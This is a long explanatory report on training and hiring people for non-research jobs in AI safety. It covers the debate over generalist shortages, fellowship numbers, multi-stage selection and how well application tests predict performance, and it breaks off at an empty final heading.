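# Training People for Non-Research Jobs in AI Safety, and Running the Programmes in Several Places

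## The jobs outside research and the usual ways into them

AI safety is the work of reducing the risk that advanced AI systems cause catastrophic harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their makers' intentions. People do this work at nonprofits, the companies that build the most capable models, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and the foundations that fund much of the rest. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the field at a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025.

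Many people in AI safety are researchers, who run experiments on AI models or study how governments might regulate them. Others choose and pay the researchers, find them an office, brief senators, or stop intruders from copying a model. The field usually calls someone who runs, manages or builds projects and organisations a "generalist". The term fits a chief of staff better than a security engineer, and it makes the jobs outside research sound more alike than they are.

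### What the work consists of

Operations staff keep an organisation running. Zijdel's *Operations in AI Safety* is a first-hand account by the programme and operations manager of Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organisations. A day in the job can include an interview with an applicant, a call to a venue, a batch of reimbursements and a question from the accountant. Zijdel describes starting a five-minute task at five o'clock to unblock a colleague and noticing at eight that ten other tasks have followed it. Zijdel advises planning for at most 80% of one's capacity, because something will always go wrong.

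Larger organisations split this work among finance or recruiting specialists, office managers and assistants. The senior roles are a chief operating officer, who sets up the systems for hiring and pay, and often a chief of staff, who takes over some of one executive's work. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites a chief of staff who ran an important hiring round and drafted the chief executive's public communications.

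People in the field also divide operations into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations means specialist support such as finance, law and human resources. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, finds that organisations can typically hire these specialists from outside the field. Soft operations means programme management, talent management and similar work, for which employers usually want context, meaning knowledge of AI safety, its organisations and its disagreements. The reasoning is that an accountant's skills carry over from any other charity, while someone who decides whom to train needs a view of what the field will need next.

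In practice the distinction is not always clear. Zurek notes that almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field, and Zijdel's own job covers both data protection and selecting founders. Zijdel thinks operations workers need only enough context to understand roughly what their organisation does and why it matters, and do not need to be able to follow a research paper.

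Programme managers run a fellowship, a conference or a series of workshops from start to finish. *Program Manager* (2025), a job advertisement from MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, describes a role that involves leading the application process, building the assessments and analysing the programme's outcomes. MATS also employs research managers, who support researchers while a more senior scientist supervises the research itself. *About my Job* is an account by a research manager who worked for MATS in London in 2025, after ten years as a technical product manager in finance. This manager met each researcher for about half an hour a week to go over results, set goals and prepare questions for the supervising scientist, and spent roughly another hour per researcher commenting on drafts, helping with job applications and dealing with logistical problems. By the end, this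 work took up less than half of the manager's time, and the rest went on managing other research managers, running events, setting up catering and looking for a new office. In the manager's experience, the job often didn't require deep technical knowledge, but a broad picture of current research was important.

Field-building is work that enlarges the AI safety field or connects the people in it, such as running fellowships and events, recruiting, and giving career advice. A career adviser at 80,000 Hours might speak to a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer in one day. A MATS programme manager is also a field-builder. 80,000 Hours uses the term more broadly, to include grantmaking and public communications.

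Grantmakers decide which projects a foundation should pay for. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they sometimes devise a project themselves and look for someone to run it, and most organisations on the 80,000 Hours job board are funded largely by grants. The biggest source of those grants is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Zurek guesses that it supplies well over half of all philanthropic money in AI safety. Its technical team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

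Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) includes an account of one Tuesday by Trevor Levin, who works on US policy grants in the organisation's Washington office. Levin began with a short meeting with a manager about priorities, then spent an hour on a call with an applicant for a large grant and a couple of hours on email. After lunch, Levin talked to another funder about investigating a project jointly and agreed with a grantee on how to judge whether a project had succeeded. Levin also spent two hours writing up a grant so that the people who make the final decision could follow the reasoning.

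Communications jobs vary by employer. ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit in London, advertised for a *Media Relations Officer*. The officer contacts journalists and broadcasters every day to book meetings for colleagues, drafts opinion pieces and press releases, and compiles a daily news round-up. ControlAI required no earlier experience of AI safety and expected the officer to learn on the job. Communications work inside an AI company is closer to the research. OpenAI's *Research Communications Manager, Safety* plans the release of safety papers with the people who wrote them and deals with the science and technology journalists who report on them.

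One example of policy work in government is the year that Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent in the office of US Senator Ben Ray Luján. As she recounts in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, she and her colleagues took two to five days to prepare him for each committee hearing. They researched the subject and the witnesses, summarised their findings in a memo of a few pages, and wrote questions that he could ask and a witness could answer within his five minutes. One morning she rewrote the questions because a flood had devastated part of New Mexico, the senator's state. AI was one of many subjects she worked on, along with broadband, privacy and telecommunications.

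Engineers build the tools that researchers use. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advertisement is for a job on the team that maintains Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing AI models. An engineer there might spend a day getting a newly published model to run on the institute's servers. During a live test of a company's model, they might have to find out why Inspect stopped working after the company changed its software.

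Security staff protect AI systems. Their main concern is often the model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* describes threats ranging from exotic attacks on the chips to an employee copying files to a personal account. Security engineers at the AI Security Institute build safe default settings into the platform its researchers use, so that they can work quickly without exposing models or data.

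### The researcher's ladder and its missing rungs

Most training in the field happens through fellowships. A fellowship is a funded, fixed-length programme that gives a selected group, the cohort, training, mentoring and usually a project. Some fellowships consist mainly of a placement, which is a period of work inside a host organisation, often paid for by the programme. Nickelson's year in the Senate was a placement. A placement doesn't count as being hired, which means getting a job after the programme ends.

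Someone who wants to become a researcher can follow a known sequence of programmes, though many people fail to get from one to the next. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, lists the sequence as BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS and then a junior research job. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI risk. ARENA is a bootcamp lasting several weeks that teaches the programming needed for safety experiments. SPAR offers part-time research projects under a mentor, and MATS offers a full-time research fellowship, which has supported 446 researchers according to its co-leader, Ryan Kidd. Each programme gives people something to show when they apply to the next, at first some knowledge and later a finished project and a mentor who can vouch for it.

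A future programme manager can start with an introductory course, as a researcher would, because it is just as useful for non-research jobs. There are fewer established steps after that. BlueDot has offered an operations bootcamp, which Zijdel recommends, but it isn't a settled part of a sequence the way ARENA is. There is no standard equivalent of SPAR, and Zijdel suggests organising events, volunteering or helping to run a student society. The most serious gap is in full-time fellowships, because research fellowships select strongly for research skills and so are a poor substitute. A few openings exist. Zurek entered the field through the field-building track of Astra, an otherwise research-centred fellowship. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, started the Generator Residency for generalists in summer 2026, with 27 residents according to *What 27 AI safety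 generalists are building this summer*.

The gap varies by job. Policy has its own fellowships and an older route through junior posts unrelated to AI. *The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide, warns that an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the time answering phones, but still recommends such posts for the contacts and the knowledge of how the institution works. Some government posts also require a particular citizenship, which a fellowship cannot provide, or a security clearance or a degree in law or policy, as Zurek points out. Experienced security professionals may not need any intermediate step before applying. 80,000 Hours tells them to start applying at once, because they can learn what they need to know about AI far faster than an AI specialist could learn security. Intermediate steps are scarcest in operations, programme management and field-building.

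People have mostly got into these jobs by improvising. Zijdel managed student theatre productions, then supported 370 student groups at Edinburgh's students' association, and was rejected many times before hearing about the Catalyze Impact job at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Levin paused a degree in law and public policy to spend a year on AI safety outreach at universities, and Coefficient Giving hired him near the end of that year. Abbey Chaver, a product manager at technology companies, met her future manager at a conference, and he put her on Coefficient Giving's recruitment list. These are all stories of people who succeeded, and Coefficient Giving published two of them to attract applicants, but they fit Zurek's view that personal connections are a generalist's most promising way in.

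Connections are easier to make in hubs, the cities where AI safety employers, offices and mentors cluster. Berkeley, in the San Francisco Bay Area, has MATS, Constellation and FAR.Labs, a co-working space with 40 members according to its operator's *Head of Communications* job advertisement. London has the AI Security Institute, a second MATS office and LISA, another co-working space. Washington is the hub for US policy, and anyone who works on it will probably have to live there or visit for long periods. Brussels is the hub for EU policy.

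### How many fellowships there are

Kairos reported in April 2026 that AI safety had about 20 fellowships for researchers, which it expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, and roughly 7 for everyone else, with around 300 fellows. Research fellows therefore outnumber the others by about seven or eight to one. Kairos published these figures while announcing the Generator Residency, so it had a reason to stress the imbalance. 80,000 Hours gives nearly the same numbers but credits them to Kairos and Constellation, so its guide doesn't independently confirm them.

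Zurek separately estimated that there are 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance alone, with a "best guess" in the mid-hundreds for the number of fellows each year. These fellows can't be added to Kairos's 300 to get a total for non-research training, because the two counts differ in what they include.

Kairos must have either split Zurek's policy fellowships between its research and non-research groups or left some of them out. If all of them were in the non-research group, that group would hold at least 15 programmes, but Kairos found 7. If all of them were in the research group, it could include at most five technical fellowships, but 80,000 Hours names six that suit technical people in its guide to AI security alone.

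Either choice would be defensible, since "policy fellowship" covers two kinds of work. One fellow might draft a senator's questions, as Nickelson did, while another spends three months at a think tank writing a paper on export controls, which is research in the ordinary sense. Zurek also warns that the number of policy fellowships is uncertain, because some programmes take governance mentors only in certain rounds or cover both governance and another subject. The totals count places rather than people, so someone who completes SPAR and MATS in the same year fills two places. Adding the 300 to the mid-hundreds would probably count some people twice, and would class others as non-researchers even though they spend their whole fellowship on research.

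## How scarce these workers are

The small number of fellowships outside research matters mainly if employers can't fill their vacancies without them, and several employers say they can't. Their evidence is almost entirely interviews and personal experience, and none of them has published hiring records.

### What employers report

Kairos and Constellation made the most direct claim of scarcity in April 2026, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, by Topaz, agucova and Bates. The paper draws on its authors' two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. It reports that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements: general competence, real knowledge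 of AI safety, and strong mission alignment, which means caring about reducing the risks of advanced AI.

The figure of "zero to five" suitable applicants is less informative than it looks, because it covers both a normal search, in which an employer with one vacancy can hire someone, and a failed one. It also matters whether the same five people are applying everywhere. The figure comes from experience and anecdotes in the authors' networks, and they don't name the organisations because they hadn't asked permission. According to a footnote, it applies mainly to nonprofits that wanted more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides, so it isn't evidence of a shortage of accountants or lawyers.

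Kairos and Constellation say generalists are harder to find than researchers, though they don't claim that generalists matter more. They estimate that a few hundred people do this work, compared with a few thousand researchers, and that the existing programmes lead to only 5 to 10 hires of field-building generalists each year. They also think the supply has shrunk. A few years ago a newcomer could start a project and show what they could do, but established organisations now do much of that work, and growing research programmes have drawn people away.

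Kairos promoted the Generator Residency and was also hiring. Around its second anniversary, it reported that it had doubled in size in six months and was recruiting for ten posts. It would therefore benefit from a larger pool of applicants, but it also knew first-hand how hard the posts were to fill.

Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili reached a more hesitant conclusion in 2026, and didn't know about the Kairos article until they were finishing their own. They approached about 20 organisations and heard back from 12. By publication, they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. Most of these people worked in field-building or governance, so the interviews are a poor guide to technical organisations. Nearly all of them indicated that organisations usually hired through personal connections. One person who matches candidates to jobs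 said about half the posts they dealt with in a year were in or close to operations.

Linnik and Ismaili were looking for such jobs themselves. Linnik had been trying to move into AI safety full-time since July 2025, and the project began with the idea of setting up fellowships for generalists. They say this background biases them towards seeing a gap. Linnik also made one of the few counts of actual vacancies, which showed real but modest demand. Over about five weeks in August and September 2025, he found 25 AI safety posts on four job boards that suited a generalist with his skills.

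Their follow-up, *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), added interviews with 18 experienced professionals who had been trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. Applicants look better in this paper than in the earlier one. Posts still stayed open for months, even though one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance.

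One organisation's count of twenty promising candidates can be consistent with a count of zero to five at another, or even at the same one, because the twenty looked good at an early stage. One employer told Linnik and Ismaili that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. It would help if employers published how many applicants they rejected at each stage and why.

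Zurek also concludes that operations jobs are among the hardest to fill, and that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce. Zurek reviewed about three years of published material, supplemented by five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals. Zurek had been involved in the field for only four months and warns that much of the material came from a few prolific sources, particularly MATS and Coefficient Giving. Linnik, Ismaili and Topaz all gave feedback on the draft. The three publications agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate surveys would be.

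MATS Research has spoken to more employers, though mostly about technical work. John Teichman conducted its 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each one can mentor only a few juniors properly, so organisations look for people who need almost no supervision and turn away promising candidates who need more. Demand was also growing for "Amplifiers", MATS's name for people who help researchers work, manage projects across organisations and turn technical findings into action.

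Research managers are one kind of Amplifier. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, describes them as a substantial bottleneck. One reason is that most people interested in AI safety would rather do research than manage it. Kidd is well placed to notice a shortage because MATS hires research managers, but his view isn't independent of the MATS interviews.

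### Beginners or experienced managers

People who agree that there is a shortage still disagree about who is missing. Kairos and Constellation think that capable juniors exist but can't prove themselves. Organisations won't give an untested junior an important operations job, and there are few places to get tested. Kairos and Constellation also think motivated juniors learn quickly enough for training to be worthwhile even if transformative AI is less than three years away.

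Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees held nearly the opposite view. They saw enough motivated juniors but too few people with years of experience in managing staff, running operations or dealing with governments. One said their colleagues in AI safety were much younger on average than those in any other sector they had worked in. 80,000 Hours and Kidd are closer to this view, at least for technical organisations. They say someone who has managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even without much direct AI experience.

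Both shortages could easily exist at once. Zurek describes employers who want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". A lack of experienced managers also makes it harder to hire beginners, because somebody has to train them. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that his organisation has run into this limit and can take on only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers. A programme that trains only juniors could therefore produce good people whom nobody has time to supervise.

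Employers could look for managers outside the field, and many experienced people do apply. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (gergo, 2025) attributes their early rejections largely to a lack of context. One skilled professional applied to be chief of staff at what is now Coefficient Giving and was rejected in the first round without understanding why. After attending an effective altruism conference, they told gergo that they now understood.

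For senior posts that require a lot of context, gergo expects employers to prefer a less experienced person who already has that context, partly because they don't want to argue with a new colleague about which risks matter and assume older people are harder to persuade. In the comments, Geoffrey Miller called this sort of assumption ageism and said it was common. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, hadn't experienced it and compared moving into AI safety to any other change of field.

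### How quickly an outsider can learn

Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought that, for most generalist jobs, an outsider could pick up enough context in a few weeks. If they are right, employers could solve much of their problem by hiring experienced managers from elsewhere and waiting a month or two. One senior professional with no experience of AI safety reportedly took a job working with outside institutions, learned enough within weeks, and made the organisation much more effective.

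Chris Leong, who used to run AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, was sceptical in a comment on their article. He thought outsiders would need a lot of individual mentoring, which he doubted anyone provides, and suspected that people who say otherwise have low standards. He argued that people in AI safety have very different views of the problem, and that a newcomer can learn a short summary of each without really understanding any of them, a mistake he had made himself.

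Leong saw two options for an employer. It can hire an outsider and severely limit how far they can rise, which might be fine for an accountant, or it can insist from the start on someone who shares its values reasonably well and can understand strategy. He added that even the accountant is a risk to the wider field, because another organisation might later hire them for a job they aren't suited to.

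Neither side has much evidence. The successful hire is a single anecdote, and Leong says he has relatively little management experience. But the disagreement seems smaller when one considers which job each side has in mind. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, hired its people and operations manager, Joping Chai, from outside the field. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a panel discussion, lists Chai's earlier employers as BCG X, Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. Someone in that job can usually rely on colleagues to decide which research is worth doing.

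A field-builder who chooses whom to train can't rely on colleagues in the same way. Zurek had already organised an effective altruism community, which is about as close as an outsider gets, but still found the change to AI safety field-building "long and bumpy" and needed a mentor and a six-month fellowship to make it. gergo likewise thinks context matters less in operations and communications than in field-building, fundraising and management. So a few weeks may well be enough for an operations manager, but there is little reason to think they are enough for a field-builder. Management is a difficult case because context seems to matter more there, but it is also where an outsider's experience would be most useful.

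For field-building, it is also unclear whether there are experienced outsiders to hire. Zurek wrote that there are "close to no pools" of them, apart from organisers in effective altruism. When one reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles don't include "field-builder". A second reader still found the claim astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is about 130 years old and has around four million members and chapters in every state. The reader pointed out that labour, religious, health and voter-registration movements have decades of similar experience, and estimated that tens of thousands of people do such work.

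The second reader's argument seems stronger. Employers can search for union organisers, but it is less clear that organising a union prepares someone to judge which researchers AI safety will need, and neither Zurek nor the reader described anyone who had tried it. In a comment on the Kairos and Constellation article, someone who runs educational programmes reported that their organisation had struggled to hire from outside because context mattered a lot. It had found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done.

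### The case that there is no general shortage

One leader whom Linnik and Ismaili interviewed, who ran a small, established research organisation, didn't have the problem. A referral had solved the organisation's most recent difficulty in operations. Linnik and Ismaili think a shortage could exist across the field without organisations with good networks noticing it. But those organisations may also have less need to advertise, so the experience of those that do advertise could make the shortage look worse than it is.

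Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, estimated in a comment on gergo's article that more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior ones are made without advertising the job. If he is roughly right, the number of good applicants per advertisement is a poor measure of how many senior people are available.

Employers may also create part of the gap by being strict about whom they hire. Linnik and Ismaili heard of organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. An anonymous commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argued that an employer who has a qualified applicant but leaves the post open over "fit" isn't short of talent. That goes too far, because a bad hire can do real damage in a small organisation. Still, an employer who leaves a post empty for six months has decided that a vacancy is less harmful than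 a bad hire, which seems inconsistent with calling the need urgent.

Applicants' experience supports some of this suspicion. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. Marais redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took courses and went to conferences, and had some promising leads but no paid contract. One commenter replied that nobody would have to do months of unpaid work if demand for generalists were that high, and that people should at least say "highly skilled generalists".

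Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how an employer could put that in an advertisement. The word "senior" discourages talented young people, and "highly skilled" mostly tests applicants' confidence. West thought referrals from trusted contacts avoided the problem, but relying on them meant hiring only from his own circle.

If many good people compete for the same post, whoever gets it makes less difference, since the employer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* raises this problem with advising people to move into the field. It applies equally to training programmes, which add much more if employers would otherwise have hired nobody.

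Pay and job security are another possible explanation. A commenter on Linnik and Ismaili's first article doubted that the jobs appealed to very capable people, because the field depends on donations that funders can withdraw. Zurek notes that technical jobs typically pay better, which helps to explain why most organisers of university AI safety groups still want to become researchers. Unlike leaders in most companies or political parties, those in the field get little extra reward for the added risk and responsibility. Seven of the 18 professionals in Linnik and Ismaili's follow-up felt that continuing to invest in the move was no longer sustainable.

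Better pay and longer contracts might therefore bring in more experienced people than another fellowship would. This is hard to judge without comparing salaries in AI safety with what the same people could earn elsewhere, and none of these writers made that comparison.

### Grantmakers as an example

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise it to 70 to 90. The bottom of the 30 to 60 range is probably too low, because *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the number at Coefficient Giving alone at about 30.

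Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than it planned, and that it had extended its latest application deadline because too few people had applied. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why bright young people couldn't do the job. Hazell had earlier seemed to tell him that it required at least six years of experience. But Muehlhauser said that recent graduates had done well in generalist grantmaking, and Hazell agreed that grantmakers didn't need to be senior.

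Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. Muehlhauser answered that his staff spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding someone to start it, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that there was a shortage. He assumed there were about 1,400 people working in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or one grantmaker for every 28 people. Many of those people work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working in the field if they had funding. This is a fair point, but nobody knows how many such people there are, so the shortage is very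 hard to measure. The number of grantmakers needed also depends on how carefully a funder wants to examine each grant. One reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower that standard, and Hazell had the impression that funders had already begun to.

### Whether demand will last

AI agents can already do some of this work. Marais built one of the two websites with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and was about to use it for the other. If agents take over much office work, people who train for operations now might find few jobs left.

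Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, and that the field already has more good ideas than people able to carry them out. Muehlhauser similarly reports that in May 2026, many employees at the leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two, and then to quickly automate thousands of other tasks and jobs.

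If they are right about the order, operations staff and programme managers would remain useful for longer than researchers, but perhaps not much longer. Training takes months, and finding a job can take many more. The argument is therefore a better reason to train generalists instead of researchers than to expect generalists to have long careers.

The MATS interviews suggest that beginners would feel the effects first. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with judgement who can deal with others and direct AI systems. Experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted bad code that someone had to rewrite later. 80,000 Hours expects a similar change in management, with more demand for experienced people who can check what AI produces and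 coordinate teams of humans and AI systems.

The MATS findings are about engineers and date from late 2025, which is a long time ago in AI. But operations could easily follow the same pattern. AI agents would first take over the reimbursements and scheduling that junior staff learn from, while organisations would still need someone to decide what to do when a venue cancels. Experienced managers would then remain scarce, and everyone else would find it harder to get a first job.

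So far AI has also created work for people who run hiring and admissions. Recruiters told Linnik and Ismaili that some CVs matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Zurek heard that fellowship staff were usually very sceptical of letting AI review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches, because it didn't seem to work well. These are anecdotes from 2026, and better models could change the situation quickly.

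Automation could affect the supply of managers too. Linnik and Ismaili suggest that organisations might turn more researchers into leaders as AI takes over research. Those researchers would already have the context employers ask for, and would compete with generalists for the same jobs.

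## How programmes choose among applicants

Training programmes face the same problem as employers, often on a larger scale. Hundreds or thousands of people apply, the staff know hardly any of them, and an application form is a poor guide to qualities such as judgement. Most programmes therefore select in several stages. The early stages take little staff time per applicant, so many people can take part, and staff spend more time on those who remain.

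### Two applications from form to offer

GovAI, a London organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, runs a three-month fellowship with an "Applied Track" for people whose projects aren't traditional research. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, the selectors look for relevant expertise, excellent work, good judgement about which projects are worth doing, and "team fit", which covers openness to feedback, intellectual honesty and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. Applicants who show signs that they could develop these strengths can also get in.

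GovAI doesn't say which quality each stage assesses, but this is fairly easy to infer. The written form shows what applicants have done and why they want to join. Those who pass take an automated test of abstract reasoning that lasts about 20 minutes. The test requires no knowledge of AI governance, so newcomers can do as well as insiders, and staff spend almost no time marking it.

The second round is a paid work test, a sample task that applicants do remotely. It lets selectors judge the quality of an applicant's work directly instead of relying on the applicant's description of it. The pay helps people who have to miss paid work to take part. In the third round, GovAI interviews applicants remotely and checks their references. An interviewer can disagree with an answer and see how the applicant responds, and a referee can confirm that the applicant ran the project on their CV. For the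 fellowship that starts in January 2027, GovAI scheduled the work test for August, the interviews for September and its decisions for October.

Talos Network, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, used a similar sequence for its spring 2026 cohort. Applicants sent a CV and answered short essay questions, which Talos expected to take less than an hour. Shortlisted applicants then did a test task of about 90 minutes and an automated interview of about 30 minutes. Talos wanted "relentless" people who produce good work under pressure in Brussels, and a timed task is a rough test of that. Finally, a staff member interviewed the remaining applicants and asked how they would handle situations in technology policy.

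Talos made its final offers after the live interview. Some fellows then had a fourth stage, an interview with an organisation that might host their placement. Fellows whom no host accepted stayed in the fellowship and moved to a "Training Track". The host think tank therefore decided only whether it had a use for the fellow, which is a narrower question than whether the fellow suited European policy work.

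Applying to Talos takes a successful applicant about five hours at most. Applications to research fellowships can take far longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours applying to MATS, which made no offer. The general form took four hours, the forms for individual research streams 13, a coding test two and a work test three. Pivotal, another research and policy fellowship, has shortened its main form to less than an hour because it realised how much time applying took.

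### How many people apply

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with offices in Washington and London, reported in its review of the year that it had chosen 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 193 (IAPS, 2025). IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27 people, which would change the rate only slightly.

Few other non-research programmes publish both the number of applicants and the number accepted. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) recalls being one of 20 people chosen from "thousands" for the spring 2025 cohort. That would be an acceptance rate of 1% or less, but it rests on a fellow's recollection, not an official count. Kairos has published the number of Generator residents but not the number of applicants.

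For comparison, Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025* is a related programme for people who report on technology and democracy. There are also usable figures for two research programmes. MATS (2026) analysed its selection process for summer 2026, and Kairos (2026) published the number of applications for the latest round of SPAR, which it runs.

| Programme | Type | Applicants or applications | Places | Share accepted |
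|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2025 | AI policy | over 5,600 | 29 | about 0.5% |
| Tech Policy Press, 2025 | Technology reporting | over 800 | 9 | about 1% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Mainly research | about 2,200 | about 120 offers | about 5.5% |
| SPAR, 2026 (Kairos) | Mainly research | 6,000 | well over 500 expected | more than 8% |

Acceptance rates depend on who can apply and whom a programme counts as an applicant. IAPS requires no technical expertise or policy experience and lets fellows work remotely, so many more people can reasonably apply, and its lower rate doesn't show that it is ten times as hard to get into as MATS. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* (2025), MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure is about 7% if it includes only the people who completed every stage.

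Even so, low acceptance rates are normal in the field. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. Rejected applicants collectively spend a lot of time applying. If each of the 5,600 applicants for the 29 IAPS places had spent only an hour on the first form, the total would be about three years of full-time work for one person.

### What a test can pick out

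One screen is rarely enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose 500 people apply and five are suitable, which is the top of the range that Kairos and Constellation gave for generalist vacancies. If the first screen passes 80% of the suitable people and 5% of the rest, it lets through four suitable people and about 25 others, so only about one in seven of those who pass is suitable.

A second screen of the same accuracy would leave about three suitable people and one unsuitable one, as long as its mistakes were independent of the first's. The programme could then choose well, but the two screens would have rejected nearly two of the five suitable applicants, and the programme would have no way of knowing who they were.

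The other illustration concerns the average quality of the people chosen. Under some simplifying assumptions, they are expected to be *r* × *i* standard deviations better than the average applicant. Here *r* is the correlation between test score and later performance, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The selection intensity, *i*, is how many standard deviations the chosen people's average test score is above the average for all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, *i* depends only on the share of applicants accepted, and is about 1.75 for the top 10% and 2.89 for the top 0.5%.

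With *r* = 0.4, a programme that accepts 10% of applicants gets people who are on average 0.70 standard deviations above the applicant mean, or better than about three-quarters of applicants. If it accepts 0.5%, roughly the rate at IAPS, they are 1.16 above, or better than about 88%. Being twenty times as selective therefore raises the average by only about two-thirds. Improving the test so that *r* = 0.5 would raise the average at a 10% acceptance rate from 0.70 to 0.88 without any more applicants.

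The formula also assumes that extra applicants are as good as the earlier ones, which often isn't true. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, but Kairos noticed that the number of good ones grew more slowly than the total. A programme in that position looks more selective, but much of the increase comes from rejecting people who were never likely to get in.

A correlation of 0.4 between assessments of candidates and their later job performance is a reasonable guess. Zurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that even the best ways of assessing candidates are "just moderately correlated with job performance". MATS has more detailed evidence, although it concerns research fellows. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows in each comparison,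 the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, which correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the weight given to each application item was fitted to ratings that were already known, and with so few fellows some of the fit will be luck.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors scored fellows separately on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, but fellows who scored well on one usually scored well on the others. MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every score.

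A timed programming test, CodeSignal, did especially badly. When MATS used it, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found almost no relationship between the scores and mentors' ratings in any of three cohorts. In all three, people with higher scores tended to get slightly lower ratings for mission alignment. MATS's analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

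That recommendation may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because mentors rated only the people who got in. If MATS accepted weak coders only when they were outstanding in some other way, the coding test would look useless among the fellows even if it had correctly excluded hundreds of others. This selection effect could also explain the link with mission alignment. It also affects MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which found almost no relationship between application scores and an outside work test among 87 people, most of whom had already done well enough to be invited.

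A programme would have to follow up the people it turned away to find out how many good applicants its test rejects. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked at 17 programmes, including Talos and the Horizon Fellowship, and found that none had published such a follow-up. The paper also cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average".

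The lesson from MATS is to use scores mainly to exclude the weakest applicants, since its analysis describes fine ranking within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". There is less evidence for generalists, as neither GovAI nor Talos gives figures for how well its work test predicts performance. In Linnik and Ismaili's interviews, employers relied on work tests more than anything else when hiring operations staff, but it was uncertain whether the tests measured the skills the jobs require.

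### Commitment or competence

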